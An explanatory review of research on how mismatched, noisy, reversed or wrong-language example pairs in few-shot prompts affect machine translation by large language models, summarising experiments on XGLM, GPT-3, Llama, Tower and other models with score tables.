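# Wrong translations among the examples in a prompt and their effect on machine translation by large language models

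## How a language model translates from examples in its prompt

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its developers train it on very large collections of text, much of it in more than one language, and it learns to translate as a by-product. People who use a model to translate often put a few finished translations into the prompt, the text the model receives before it writes, and place the new sentence after them. Researchers call this few-shot prompting or in-context learning. It requires no retraining, and in some languages it more than doubles the translation's score. It also makes the translation depend on the examples, which can be wrong. A sentence may be paired with the wrong translation, the text may be damaged, or a translation that passes through a third language may contain a false link.

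### The prompt and the prediction

A short prompt for translation from German into English might look like this:

```
Die Apotheke schließt um sechs Uhr. = The pharmacy closes at six o'clock.
Nehmen Sie die Tabletten nach dem Essen ein. = Take the tablets after meals.
Nehmen Sie die Tropfen vor dem Schlafengehen ein. =
```

The pharmacy line and the tablets line are examples, which many papers call demonstrations or shots. Each has a German source side and an English target side. The last line holds the test sentence, which the user wants translated into English, and ends at the equals sign. A good continuation is "Take the drops before going to bed."

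The equals-sign layout comes from Agrawal, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Examples Selection for Machine Translation*, who worked with XGLM, a multilingual model with 7.5 billion parameters. They describe the prediction with a formula that, without its index for the individual test sentence, reads:

$$\hat{y}_{t} = \arg\max_{y'} \; P(y' \mid x^{p}, \hat{y}_{<t}; \theta)$$

Here $x^{p}$ is the whole prompt, which consists of the examples $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_k, y_k)$ followed by the test sentence. The term $\hat{y}_{<t}$ is the output so far, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. For every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary, the model computes the probability $P$ that this token comes next. It appends the most probable token to the output and repeats the calculation with the longer output.

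Suppose the output so far is "Take the". The next word should be "drops", because the test sentence contains *Tropfen*. But "tablets" is also plausible, because it followed "Take the" one line earlier. Nothing in the formula marks an example as correct. A wrong translation pair enters the calculation the same way as a correct one, as text to the left of the output, and only the model's prior knowledge, stored in $\theta$, can counteract it. The model also conditions each token on those it has already chosen, so one word carried over from a bad example can lead to errors in the rest of the sentence.

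Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Cracks*, write the same kind of prediction with the sentence and the added material kept apart:

$$P(y \mid x, c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x, c)$$

Here $x$ is the sentence to translate and $c$ is any context the prompt adds to it. Separating the two lets a researcher test the effect of wrong examples by holding $x$ fixed, corrupting $c$ and comparing the outputs.

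### The task and the material

An example can establish the task, which is to translate into a particular language and format. It can also supply material for the test sentence, such as a term or a turn of phrase. The pharmacy line only establishes the task. The tablets line does both, since its German frame *Nehmen Sie die … ein* recurs in the test sentence and its English side shows how to translate it.

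Agrawal and colleagues measured the two roles separately. To find a good example for the task alone, they tried each of 100 training pairs as the only example in the prompt and kept the one that gave the best translations of a development set. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. On German-to-English news, XGLM reached 32.16 BLEU with that single pair and 31.26 with sixteen random pairs. The single pair did slightly worse than the sixteen for translation out of English. So one clean pair unrelated to the test sentence can be enough to show the model the task.

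The content of the examples matters more where texts repeat themselves. On legal documents, the best all-purpose legal pair gave 32.10 BLEU, while one pair retrieved for its word overlap with each test sentence gave 55.46. The outputs followed the retrieved pairs closely. After an example heading that asked how to take the drug Singulair, the model translated the same heading for Evoltra by changing only the name. On translations of the Koran, however, the retrieved pair scored slightly below the all-purpose one (13.76 against 14.68). The search compared only source sides. Those it retrieved resembled the test sentences well enough, but their target sides, which the model reuses, had little in common with the reference translations.

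Bouthors, Crego and Yvon (2026), in *Reasoning about In-Context Samples for Machine Translation*, make this reuse an explicit step. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, to list matching fragments, such as "raised funds" and "a levé des fonds", before it translates. For each fragment, the model can take the translation from a retrieved example, adapt a similar one or produce a new one. On average, the version with fragments beat an otherwise similar model without them in 14 of the 16 combinations of subject and language.

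### Kinds of model, and the baseline

How much the task role matters depends on the model's training. A base model, such as XGLM, has been trained only to predict text, and examples are the usual way to get a translation out of it. A chat model, which papers also call an instruct model, has been trained further on instructions and replies, so the words "translate into English" can set the task without an example. Chat prompts normally contain both an instruction and examples. The prompt in *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (Salim, Carlin and colleagues, 2026) opens with an instruction to translate accurately, continues with pairs labelled by language, and names both languages again before the test sentence. Some chat models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

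Translation-tuned models have had additional training on translation. They include Bouthors and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Meta's OMT-LLaMA family, which was built to cover 1,600 languages and can also draw on retrieved translations (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026, *Omnilingual MT*). These models have already been trained to translate, so the examples in the prompt mainly supply material for the translation. A bad pair might therefore cause a base model to fail altogether, but cause a translation-tuned model only to get a term wrong in an otherwise sound sentence.

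Researchers usually judge the effect of an example by comparing the model's translation with the zero-shot baseline, which is the same model's translation of the same test sentence from a prompt with no examples. A wrong example has still helped on balance if the translation scores above this baseline, and has hurt if it scores below.

Some prompts also include a translation of the source sentence into a third language, called the pivot. When few direct translations exist between two languages, such as German and Khasi, a system may first translate the German into English and then the English into Khasi. If the prompt for the final step includes both the German original and the English pivot, the model can follow either one where their meanings differ.

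### What the scores measure

BLEU compares the output with a reference, a human translation of the test sentence, by matching sequences of up to four words. chrF++ matches sequences of up to six characters and up to two words, so it gives some credit for a correct stem with a wrong ending, which suits languages with rich inflection. Papers usually report chrF++ out of 100, but Salim and colleagues report it as a fraction, so their gain of 0.04 corresponds to 4 points elsewhere. COMET is a neural model trained to predict human ratings from the source sentence, the output and the reference. Reference-free scoring estimates quality from the source and the output alone.

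Metrics based on word overlap can score a dangerous mistranslation above a correct translation. If the reference is "Take the drops before going to bed", the output "Take the drops at bedtime" is correct but shares only three words with it. The output "Take the tablets before going to bed" names the wrong medicine but shares six, so it scores higher. Agrawal and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when an example that contained "we're" led XGLM to write "I'm" and "It's" where the references had "I am" and "It is". BLEU fell although the meaning was intact.

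COMET should be better at judging meaning, but its training does not cover every language or every kind of sentence. Lu, Jhajj and colleagues (2026) could not use it in *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* because it does not cover the ten languages they studied. Sun and colleagues tested it on idioms by comparing its scores with linguists' ratings of 50 sentences per language pair. The correlation was 0.42 for Finnish to English, 0.32 for Japanese and 0.57 for French, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Alastruey and colleagues warn that reference-free scores also need to be checked for each language, and in rare languages a fluent output may have nothing to do with the source.

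Even an accurate score would not show what caused an error. If the model writes "tablets" for *Tropfen*, it may have copied the word from the example above, or it may not know the German word. Sun and colleagues note that COMET cannot distinguish errors caused by misreading the source from those caused by relying too much on the added context. A change of style or a slip into the wrong language can also lower the score similarly. A fall in BLEU after a wrong example is inserted shows that the example did harm on average, but finding out whether the model copied the error requires reading the outputs, or at least comparing them with the baseline and the wrong text.

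### Where examples still matter

Current models translate widely used languages well from an instruction alone. Examples help most with languages that the training data barely covered. Lu and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with 0 to 1,000 examples on translation from English into ten such languages, including Efik, Ladin and Tamazight. Going from 0 to 1,000 examples raised the chrF++ score by 3.7 to 35.6 points, depending on the language. Translation into English improved much less.

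The examples also helped about as much as fine-tuning. Without examples, the open model Gemma 3 27B scored 19.8 chrF++ from English into Efik. Fine-tuning on 1,012 sentence pairs raised the score to 27.3, while 25 retrieved examples without fine-tuning raised it to 28.4. *BM25-Augmented Many-Shot Translation for Low-Resource North-Eastern Indian Languages* (Dhawan, Driggers-Ellis and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in a 2026 shared task on eleven languages of north-eastern India. The entry used Gemini 2.5 Flash with up to 129 examples per prompt and no fine-tuning, and had the best scores from English into Karbi and Nagamese.

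Specialised language is the other main case where examples help. Mutal, Rubino and Bouillon (2025), in *Factors Affecting Translation Quality in In-context Learning for Multilingual Medical Domain*, tested the chat model Mistral-7B-Instruct on translation among 16 languages. On short questions and instructions from doctors to patients, a single retrieved example raised the average chrF score from 20.01 to 48.20. On research summaries the gain was only about four points, perhaps because the model's training data already included those public texts.

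Professional translators keep stores of past translations, known as translation memories, because someone has already checked the terms and phrasing in them. Bouthors and colleagues give this as the reason such stores have outlived several generations of translation software. A glossary entry works similarly, as an example one term long. In a terminology task from English into German, Spanish and Russian, *It Takes Two* (2025) found that translations were often better when the model could use the supplied terms flexibly than when it had to use them strictly. Strict use also requires the system to reproduce any error in the glossary.

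### How wrong examples get in

The languages that gain most from examples tend to have the worst collections of sentence pairs to draw them from. Most large collections come from programs that search the web for pages in two languages and match up their sentences. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) had volunteers check samples of about 100 lines per language, focusing on the smallest languages. The table gives the average over the audited languages, each weighted equally. Nearly all the text outside the table's categories was in the wrong language or was not language at all.

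| Collection | Correct pairs | Right languages, wrong translation |
|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 29% | 29% |
| ParaCrawl | 76% | 19% |
| WikiMatrix | 24% | 68% |

These figures are rough and come partly from people who did not speak the language. The volunteers were told to be lenient, so the true quality may be lower. One faulty pair matched "Ask a question" with a Turkish line that translates the phrase correctly but also includes "selection by use", apparently from a neighbouring menu.

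Automatic ranking removes only some of the faulty pairs. Fernando, Ranathunga and de Silva (2025), in *Improving the quality of Web-mined Parallel Corpora of Low-Resource Languages*, used three multilingual models to rank sentence pairs in Sinhala, Tamil and English by the similarity of their two sides. Professional translators still found faulty pairs among the top 100,000. In one, the English side gives a camera 16.0 million effective pixels, while the Tamil side gives a sensor resolution of 20.1 million and leaves the rest in English. A program that rewards shared numbers and words would rate such a pair as well matched. Lu and colleagues add that reference translations in very small languages may also contain errors, which would make scores based on them unreliable.

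Machines also write many of the pairs. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, found that low-quality machine translation dominates the translated web text in less widely used languages, so crawling the web for human translations in those languages will mostly yield machine translations. Researchers also produce machine-translated pairs on purpose. Salim and colleagues had GPT-5 translate Javanese and Sundanese sentences into English and Indonesian, and chose that direction because errors are less likely when the output is in a larger language. This leaves the Javanese and Sundanese text as originally written, with any translation mistakes in the English or Indonesian.

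Even a store of correct translation pairs can yield a bad prompt if the search goes wrong. Dhawan and colleagues found that their earlier system for Spanish and Indigenous American languages always searched the Spanish side of the pairs, even when translating into Spanish. When the query is in an Indigenous language, a search by shared words finds almost no matches, and the pairs it returns may be correct but useless. Nobody had noticed the error, because the earlier task required translation only out of Spanish. Searches for the meaning of idioms can fail in other ways. The Finnish *kankkulan kaivoon* means "down the drain", but a source that lacks the idiom may give the literal "to Kankkula's well". Sun and colleagues describe how partial matches and unfamiliar word forms can also bring unrelated material into the prompt.

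Finally, people plant wrong examples deliberately. An attacker who can write to a shared store of translations could do this, but experimenters planted most of the deliberate errors in the literature, because they need to know exactly which pair is wrong and what a correct translation would be.

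## Mismatched pairs and damaged text

Some kinds of error in a translation example do far more harm than others. The table shows the main kinds applied to the pharmacy pair from the prompt above, whose correct form is "Die Apotheke schließt um sechs Uhr. = The pharmacy closes at six o'clock."

| Error | What it breaks | The pharmacy pair with the error |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched pair | The pairing | Die Apotheke schließt um sechs Uhr. = Take the tablets after meals. |
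| Jumbled source | The source text | Uhr schließt sechs die um Apotheke. = The pharmacy closes at six o'clock. |
| Jumbled target | The target text | Die Apotheke schließt um sechs Uhr. = Closes six the at o'clock pharmacy. |
| Wrong target language | The language | Die Apotheke schließt um sechs Uhr. = La farmacia cierra a las seis. |
| Wrong source language | The language | La farmacia cierra a las seis. = The pharmacy closes at six o'clock. |
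| Reversed pair | The direction | The pharmacy closes at six o'clock. = Die Apotheke schließt um sechs Uhr. |

In a mismatched pair, the extreme form of a misaligned example, both sentences are sound but unrelated. "The pharmacy closes at seven o'clock" would be a milder misalignment, like the two camera resolutions that Fernando and colleagues found. Experimenters have mostly inserted mismatched pairs.

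The two jumbled rows are examples of damaged text, but they keep much of the pairing, since "pharmacy" still appears opposite *Apotheke*. The two Spanish rows keep the meaning and change only the language.

Before large language models came into use, *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation* (2018) compared several similar faults in the training data of German-to-English systems. The most harmful was a target side that repeated the source. When such lines amounted to 20% of the clean data, 60% of the system's output sentences were copies of the source. Faults on the source side did little harm. This ranking may not apply to prompts, because bad pairs in a prompt, unlike those in training data, do not change the model's parameters.

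### Jumbled words and shuffled translations

In *Dissecting In-Context Learning of Translations in GPTs*, Raunak, Awadalla and Menezes (2023) planted errors in prompts for OpenAI's GPT-3 family, mainly the model text-davinci-002. They tested translation in both directions between English and German and between English and Russian, using 100 news sentences per direction from WMT-21, the 2021 round of an annual translation competition. They started with prompts containing one to eight good examples, with each sentence preceded by the name of its language. They then jumbled the words of the source sentences, jumbled or reversed the words of the translations, or shuffled the translations among the examples.

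They scored the results with COMET-QE, a variant of COMET that doesn't need reference translations. This metric can give a high score to an output that just repeats the source, so they replaced every output that was in the source language with an empty one.

Jumbling the source sides of the examples made almost no difference, but jumbling the target sides did serious harm, which grew with the number of examples. With jumbled or reversed targets, the translations were much worse than with no examples at all. The asymmetry held in all four translation directions and in the other GPT-3 models tested. Exact scores are reported for two later models translating from English into German. COMET-KIWI is a newer reference-free metric.

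| Model and metric | Clean examples | Jumbled source | Jumbled target |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, COMET-QE | 34.21 | 35.20 | 25.45 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct-0914, COMET-QE | 33.64 | 34.35 | 24.42 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, COMET-KIWI | 83.75 | 83.94 | 73.26 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct-0914, COMET-KIWI | 83.94 | 83.85 | 72.72 |

Raunak and colleagues conclude that the target text matters most, the pairing less, and the source text little. The last conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. A jumbled German sentence still contains all its words, so the model can still match *Apotheke* with "pharmacy". The result shows only that the order of the source words hardly matters. Removing the source content would require substituting a different sentence, which would create a mismatched pair.

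Shuffling the targets does produce mismatched pairs. It made no difference with a single example, since a single target has nowhere else to go, and it did more harm as the number of examples rose. Part of that rise may come from the method. In a purely random shuffle of $k$ targets, each has a chance of $1/k$ of landing beside its own source, so the expected share of mismatched pairs is

$$1 - \frac{1}{k}$$

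Randomly shuffling the translations among the examples mismatches, on average, half the pairs with two examples, three quarters with four and seven eighths with eight. A longer prompt would therefore contain both more wrong pairs and a higher proportion of them. Every correct translation remains in the prompt, though often paired with the wrong source sentence.

The same researchers also tested adding target text to a prompt that had no examples. From English into German, one random German sentence with no source beside it raised the COMET-QE score of text-davinci-002 from 32.29 to 36.10, while a full, correct example raised it to 39.92. From English into Russian, a random Russian sentence raised the score from 35.39 to 37.86, about as much as a full example did (37.92). Some of this gain probably comes from output in the right language, because models prompted without examples often write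 in the wrong one. When the model wrote the additional German sentence itself, COMET-QE rose to 37.65, but BLEU rose only from 22.6 to 23.1.

### Eight mismatched pairs and a score of zero

Mismatched pairs had a far worse effect in *Multilingual Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The experiments used XGLM, and each prompt held eight examples in the bare equals-sign layout, with no instruction or language names. The test sentences came from FLORES-101, which contains the same sentences in 101 languages. The table gives BLEU scores.

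| Examples in the prompt | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sentence pairs | 37.37 | 26.49 | 19.86 | 11.07 |
| One correct pair, repeated | 35.12 | 19.66 | 17.87 | 7.86 |
| Single words from a dictionary | 25.10 | 5.84 | 2.81 | 2.24 |
| Whole documents | 8.01 | 2.05 | 4.48 | 2.20 |
| Mismatched pairs | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 1.16 |

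The dictionary entries and European Parliament documents are correct translations, but they still lowered scores severely. XGLM apparently treated the length of the examples as part of the task. A prompt with this layout can therefore lead to a very low score even if it contains no false translations. Repeating one correct pair did less harm, lowering the score by about 2 points from German into English and 7 from English into German.

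Zhu and colleagues take the zero scores as evidence that the model has to learn from the examples that the two sides should share a meaning. The scores may also reflect a change of task. With no instruction in the prompt, eight unrelated pairs show only that some English sentence should follow the equals sign. A model that responded with an arbitrary English sentence would score close to zero even if it could translate as well as before, and BLEU would not distinguish that sentence from a garbled translation.

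A later survey, *Bridging the Linguistic Divide* (2025), warns in general terms that mismatched examples can cause translation to fail completely. The zero scores support that warning only for one base model and one bare prompt layout.

### Why the two results differ

In the GPT-3 models, shuffling the translations among the examples did less harm than jumbling the words within each translation. In XGLM, mismatched pairs brought BLEU scores close to zero. The two studies used different metrics, prompts, models and ways of mismatching the pairs.

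The choice of metric explains little of the difference between the two results. COMET-QE and BLEU have different scales, so a fall of 9 points on one cannot be compared with a fall of 37 on the other. BLEU also gives low scores to near misses, but translations that were merely awkward would not score 0.00 over a whole test set.

How the pairs were mismatched could matter more. Raunak and colleagues shuffled the correct translations within the prompt, which may have left some pairs intact. Zhu and colleagues do not say where their wrong translations came from. If all eight pairs were wrong, the model had no correct one to follow. In a related test with reversed examples, XGLM translated much better with one intact pair among eight than with none. A single intact pair might also help among mismatched ones, but that is a guess.

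The GPT-3 prompts had labels such as "English:" and "German:", which suggest translation even when the pairs do not match. But adding these labels to XGLM's prompt would not give a clean comparison, because Zhu and colleagues got only 16.95 BLEU from German into English with the labelled layout, even with correct examples. This was the lowest score among the 14 layouts they tried.

Raith's (2025) bachelor's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Towards a Better Understanding of In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*, provides evidence that the effect of mismatched pairs depends on the model. Raith tested the chat model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the translation-tuned TowerInstruct 7B in 14 directions among English, German, Czech, Ukrainian and Nepali. He paired each source sentence in the examples with a target sentence drawn at random from the dataset, but kept an instruction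 to translate that named both languages.

Llama's COMET scores fell quickly in every translation direction and fell further with more mismatched examples. Tower's fell more slowly, especially between English and German, which were both in its translation training. Both models ended below their zero-shot baselines. Mismatched pairs therefore lowered scores even with a clear instruction, but the size of the drop depended on the model.

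The comparison does not isolate the effect of translation training, because Tower is built on the older Llama 2, which Raith tested only with correct examples. Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024), in *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, compared Tower with Llama 2 on prompts with five correct examples. They used an attribution method, which estimates how much each part of the prompt contributes to the output. The examples contributed much less in Tower than in Llama 2. A version of Tower with additional training only on single-language text behaved much like Llama 2, so the translation pairs in Tower's training data probably caused the difference.

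Translation training thus plausibly protects models against mismatched pairs, but it does not explain the gap between GPT-3 and XGLM, since neither model was tuned for translation. The gap could come from GPT-3's greater size, its training on instructions or the labels in its prompts. None of these studies ran both models on the same mismatched prompts, so any choice among these reasons is conjecture.

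### Milder damage in smaller models

Text in real collections rarely has all its words in random order. In *An Empirical Study of In-context Learning in LLMs for Machine Translation*, Chitale, Gala and Dabre (2024) introduced errors more like those made in typing and scanning. Span noise deletes or replaces characters in short stretches, as in "The phxrmac closes a six o'clock". Another kind of error imitates faulty text recognition by joining and splitting words, as in "The pharmacycloses at s ix o'clock". The researchers also reordered or repeated words, and added or removed punctuation.

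They applied the noise at levels from 10% to 75%, to either the source sides or the target sides of all the examples, in prompts with one, four or eight examples and a clear instruction. They translated between English and three European languages with the Llama models, and between English and three Indian languages with the BLOOM models. All six models had about 7 billion parameters. They scored the translations with chrF++.

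| Model | Kind of model | Effect of noise in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Base | Scores often rose |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Chat | Fairly robust |
| ALMA-7B | Llama 2, tuned for translation | Sensitive to source noise and to span noise in the target |
| BLOOM-7B | Base | Robust in general, but sensitive to repeated words |
| BLOOMZ-7B | BLOOM, tuned on many tasks | Highly vulnerable, including to source noise |
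| BLOOM-7B-FT | BLOOM, tuned for translation | The most robust of the BLOOM models |

Target noise generally did more harm than source noise, as in GPT-3, though ALMA and BLOOMZ were exceptions. Span noise was the most harmful kind for most of the models. BLOOMZ was vulnerable mainly when translating out of English, and only span noise hurt it when translating into English. Translation training did not always protect models from noise, since ALMA had such training and was more sensitive than the Llama 2 base model.

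Llama 2 7B's scores rose under several kinds of noise, in both translation directions, whether the noise was on the source or the target side. The reason is unclear, and neither of two possible explanations has been tested directly. Chitale and colleagues suggest that the noise acts as a form of regularisation, which in training keeps a model from fitting its data too closely. This is an analogy, because a prompt does not change the model's parameters. The other possible explanation is that the gains are percentages of the score with clean examples, so noise can seem to help if that score was poor. In a separate experiment with clean prompts, Chitale and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B translated poorly.

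Raith found even milder effects after moving only 20% or 40% of the words in the examples to random places, whereas Raunak and colleagues had randomised the word order of whole target sentences. The change made a negligible difference to both Llama and Tower. Swapped letters did more harm than moved words, and Llama was more sensitive to them than Tower. In Llama, errors on both sides of an example did less harm than errors on the target side alone. Tower showed the opposite pattern when translating from German into English. It coped with typing errors on one side alone but lost much of its quality when both sides had them.

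Four studies, counting the 2018 work on training data, broadly agree that damage to the target side is worse than damage to the source side. The attribution results of Zaranis and colleagues seem to contradict this, since the source side of each example contributed more to the output than the target side in every model and direction they tested. Both findings can hold because they measure different things. As the jumbling experiment suggests, a model may draw heavily on the words of the source side but be little affected when they are in the wrong order. Raith notes the same apparent contradiction but does not resolve it.

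None of this noise changes a fact, and Chitale and colleagues note that they did not test replacing names or numbers. A model that tolerates a typo such as "six o'lcock" might still copy an incorrect "seven o'clock" from a clean, fluent example, and average scores would hardly show the error.

### Wrong instructions and wrong languages

The wording around the examples matters much less than the examples themselves. Chitale and colleagues kept the examples correct but removed the instruction, made it generic, reversed the languages in it or replaced it with one for another task, such as judging the sentiment of a review. The models still translated into the right language, with slightly lower quality. The chat models were somewhat sensitive to these changes when the prompt held only one example, but less so with more.

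Zhu and colleagues had found much the same in XGLM. When "can be summarized as" joined the two sides of each pair, the German-to-English score was 37.46, as good as with the equals sign. The score was 23.00 with "is equivalent to" and 23.50 with "is not equivalent to". In *Large Language Models Might Not Care What You Are Saying* (2024), prompts that described their examples with random nouns did better than a plain prompt.

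False language labels also have little effect. Raith labelled the target side of every example as French, whatever its real language. In the toy prompt this would give "French: The pharmacy closes at six o'clock." Both models' scores hardly changed. In these tests the translations depended on the text of the examples and very little on the labels.

Examples with the wrong source language are often harmless. Chitale and colleagues tested this by asking models to translate, for example, from Czech into Russian after examples from German, English or Hindi into Russian. On average, the source language of the examples made only a marginal difference, and BLOOMZ did better with a randomly chosen source language than with the correct one. The instruction in their prompts named only the target language, so the examples did not contradict it. When a source language has few translation pairs, pairs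 from other source languages may therefore work as examples, provided the target language is right.

The finding has exceptions. Zhu and colleagues report that examples from other language pairs made XGLM's German-to-English translation worse but usually improved its Chinese-to-English translation. XGLM was already much worse at translating from Chinese (19.86 BLEU, against 37.37 from German), so correct Chinese examples may have helped it less.

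A target side in the wrong language does more harm. Raith replaced the target sides of all examples with Spanish translations, while the instruction still named the real target language. Tower was almost unaffected when translating into English. When it translated into Czech or Ukrainian, which were not in its translation training, it produced Spanish more often as the number of examples grew. Llama wrote Spanish even when the instruction specified English, a language it handles very well.

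In translation among Czech, Ukrainian and Nepali, by contrast, Llama's COMET scores were higher with Spanish examples than with no examples. Raith suggests that the model drew useful meaning from the Spanish. But Raith also notes that COMET can fail to detect which language an output is in, and Llama's Czech-to-Ukrainian output contained more and more Spanish. Some of the gain may therefore come from COMET giving high scores to good translations into the wrong language.

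Both models also did worse when the examples contained only target sentences than when they contained full pairs. Llama's scores between English and German fell below the zero-shot baseline, and some of its translations into English came out in German. GPT-3 had gained from a single target sentence without a source, so this result does not hold for all models. The prompts also differed, as GPT-3's used the sentence as context, while Llama's presented several target sentences as examples.

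### Newer models

In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) tested two of these errors on more recent base models, including Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2. In one set of prompts, they replaced the translations in five examples with random sentences in the right language. In the other, the translations were correct but in the wrong languages. They wanted to find which attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, respond to each error.

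They ran a model on a faulty prompt, replaced the output of one head with its average output on correct prompts, and measured how far the probability of the correct next token recovered. For each error, fewer than 1% of the heads made a marked difference. The heads that mattered for the pairing were mostly different from those that mattered for the language. In Gemma 3 12B, the top 5% of heads for each overlapped by 0.13, where 1 means identical sets. This supports treating a wrong pairing and a wrong language as separate errors in newer models too. It does not show how much either error lowers translation quality, because they measured only the probability of a single token.

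*Leveraging Domain Knowledge at Inference Time for LLM Translation* (2025) reports that six fixed examples from the right field raised Gemini's scores by less than one point on each test set. It concludes that models that already translate well without examples benefit from them mainly by picking up the style of the field. Llama's switch from English to Spanish suggests that wrong examples can still harm even such models, since Llama did not need examples to translate into English but followed the wrong ones anyway.

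The benefit of examples that Lu and colleagues found in little-known languages also appears in newer models. *A Komi-Yazva--Russian Parallel Corpus and Evaluation Protocol* (2026) tested translation between Russian and Komi-Yazva, a small language of the Urals, with zero, four and eight examples in the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20 all improved consistently with examples, and most of the gain came from the first four. The study used only correct examples, so it did not test how these models respond to mismatched ones in a language where they have little prior knowledge to counter the errors.

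## The number and position of bad examples

The largest losses described so far came from prompts in which every example was bad. A prompt drawn from a real collection is more likely to contain a few bad examples among good ones, and the harm then depends on their number and position.

### A single example

A prompt with only one example has no good pair to offset a bad one. Agrawal and colleagues tested 100 candidate pairs as the only example while looking for the best all-purpose one. They used XGLM to translate news between English and German and between English and Russian, and its scores within a single direction differed by up to 20 BLEU points depending on the pair. Pairs that worked well in one direction tended to work well in the opposite direction, which suggests that the differences came from the quality of the pairs themselves.

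The best pairs did not need to resemble the test sentences. The best one for German to English was a parliamentary sentence about soil quality, and the best for Russian to English was a notice about browser cookies. Both were well-formed and accurately translated. To measure this, the researchers compared the ten best pairs with random ones. An alignment program matched 93% of the words in the best German-to-English pairs with a word on the other side, against 84% in random pairs. The figures were 89% and 66% for Russian to English, but only 83% and 82% for English to German. In all four directions, a separate translation model also gave the target sides of the best pairs a higher probability, given their sources, than those of random pairs.

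A larger pool of candidate pairs hardly improved the best score but contained many more failures. With 1,000 candidates instead of 100, the top German-to-English score on the development set rose from 35.82 to 36.29 BLEU. The average fell from 34.06 to 29.95, and the standard deviation rose from 0.96 to 9.55. These figures would fit a pool in which roughly one pair in eight failed almost completely and the rest worked about as well as the average pair in the smaller pool. A random hundred from such a pool would almost certainly include several failures, so the two pools probably differed in quality.

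One good example pair can undo most of the harm done by a bad one. In German-to-English translation, the best pair alone gave 32.14 BLEU and the worst, a noisy and unrelated one, gave 1.12. With both in the prompt, XGLM scored 31.43 when the bad pair came first and 25.54 when it came last. Both scores are above 16.63, the average of the two pairs' separate scores.

### From one reversed pair to eight

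Zhu and colleagues gave XGLM eight correct translation pairs and varied how many of them they reversed in direction. The reversed pairs came either at the start of the prompt or at the end, next to the test sentence. The table gives the BLEU score and, in brackets, that score as a share of the score with no reversed pairs.

| Reversed pairs | German to English, at start | German to English, at end | English to German, at start | English to German, at end |
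|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 37.37 (100%) | 37.37 (100%) | 26.49 (100%) | 26.49 (100%) |
| 1 of 8 | 37.74 (101%) | 36.05 (96%) | 26.75 (101%) | 23.96 (90%) |
| 2 of 8 | 37.29 (100%) | 36.79 (98%) | 26.89 (102%) | 24.66 (93%) |
| 3 of 8 | 36.82 (99%) | 35.67 (95%) | 26.44 (100%) | 24.34 (92%) |
| 4 of 8 | 36.60 (98%) | 35.18 (94%) | 26.23 (99%) | 22.17 (84%) |
| 5 of 8 | 35.61 (95%) | 31.93 (85%) | 25.58 (97%) | 17.47 (66%) |
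| 6 of 8 | 30.49 (82%) | 20.71 (55%) | 22.42 (85%) | 8.73 (33%) |
| 7 of 8 | 14.60 (39%) | 5.36 (14%) | 12.51 (47%) | 3.19 (12%) |
| 8 of 8 | 3.42 (9%) | 3.42 (9%) | 3.10 (12%) | 3.10 (12%) |

Position matters most when few correct pairs remain. With seven reversed pairs, the single correct one raised the German-to-English score from 3.42 to 14.60 when it came last, but only to 5.36 when it came first. Small differences in the table mean little; for instance, two reversed pairs at the end did slightly less harm than one.

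If the model simply averaged its examples, the score would fall in proportion to the number of reversed pairs. Half the pairs reversed would give about 20 BLEU from German to English, but the actual scores were above 35. Unequal weights might seem to explain this, since a model may give more weight to later examples. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, a study of classification and reasoning tasks, write the total weight of the altered examples as

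$$m = \sum_{i \in I} w_i$$

Here $I$ is the set of altered examples and $w_i$ is the model's weight on example $i$. The weights of all the examples add up to 1.

Simple averaging cannot fit the losses from reversing example pairs, whatever fixed weight each position has. If the score fell in proportion to $m$, the losses from reversing the first four pairs and the last four separately would add up to the loss from reversing all eight. From German to English, the separate losses are 0.77 and 2.19 BLEU, but reversing all eight pairs lowers the score by 33.95. From English to German, the separate losses are 0.26 and 4.32, and the loss for all eight is 23.39.

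The curve looks more like the model switching tasks. XGLM kept translating in the right direction when about half the pairs were in that direction, and failed when only one or two were. With all eight pairs reversed, every example in the German-to-English prompt has German to the right of the equals sign, so the model may have continued in German. German output would still earn a few BLEU points for names and numbers that also appear in the English reference.

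The switch may happen at different points for different sentences. If each output were either as good as with a clean prompt or as bad as with a fully reversed one, about half of the German-to-English outputs would have failed when the last six pairs were reversed, and 94% when the last seven were. But outputs that mix the two languages could produce the same BLEU scores, and Zhu and colleagues report no other measure.

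A reversed pair is still a correct translation, so this experiment tests only whether good examples can override bad ones in showing the model what the task is. Good examples may not override a mistranslated word. If one example translates *Tropfen* as "tablets" and the other seven are about opening hours, those seven contain no evidence against the error, and only the model's prior knowledge can counter it.

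### Clean and noisy examples in one prompt

Chitale and colleagues mixed clean examples with damaged ones, using the character and word noise from their main experiment. With four examples, they tried these orders:

- three clean, then one noisy
- one noisy, then three clean
- one clean, then three noisy
- three noisy, then one clean

The prompts with eight examples contained seven noisy ones instead of three. The most harmful order overall was one clean example followed by noisy ones. The same number of noisy examples did less harm when the clean one came last, so position mattered as well as number.

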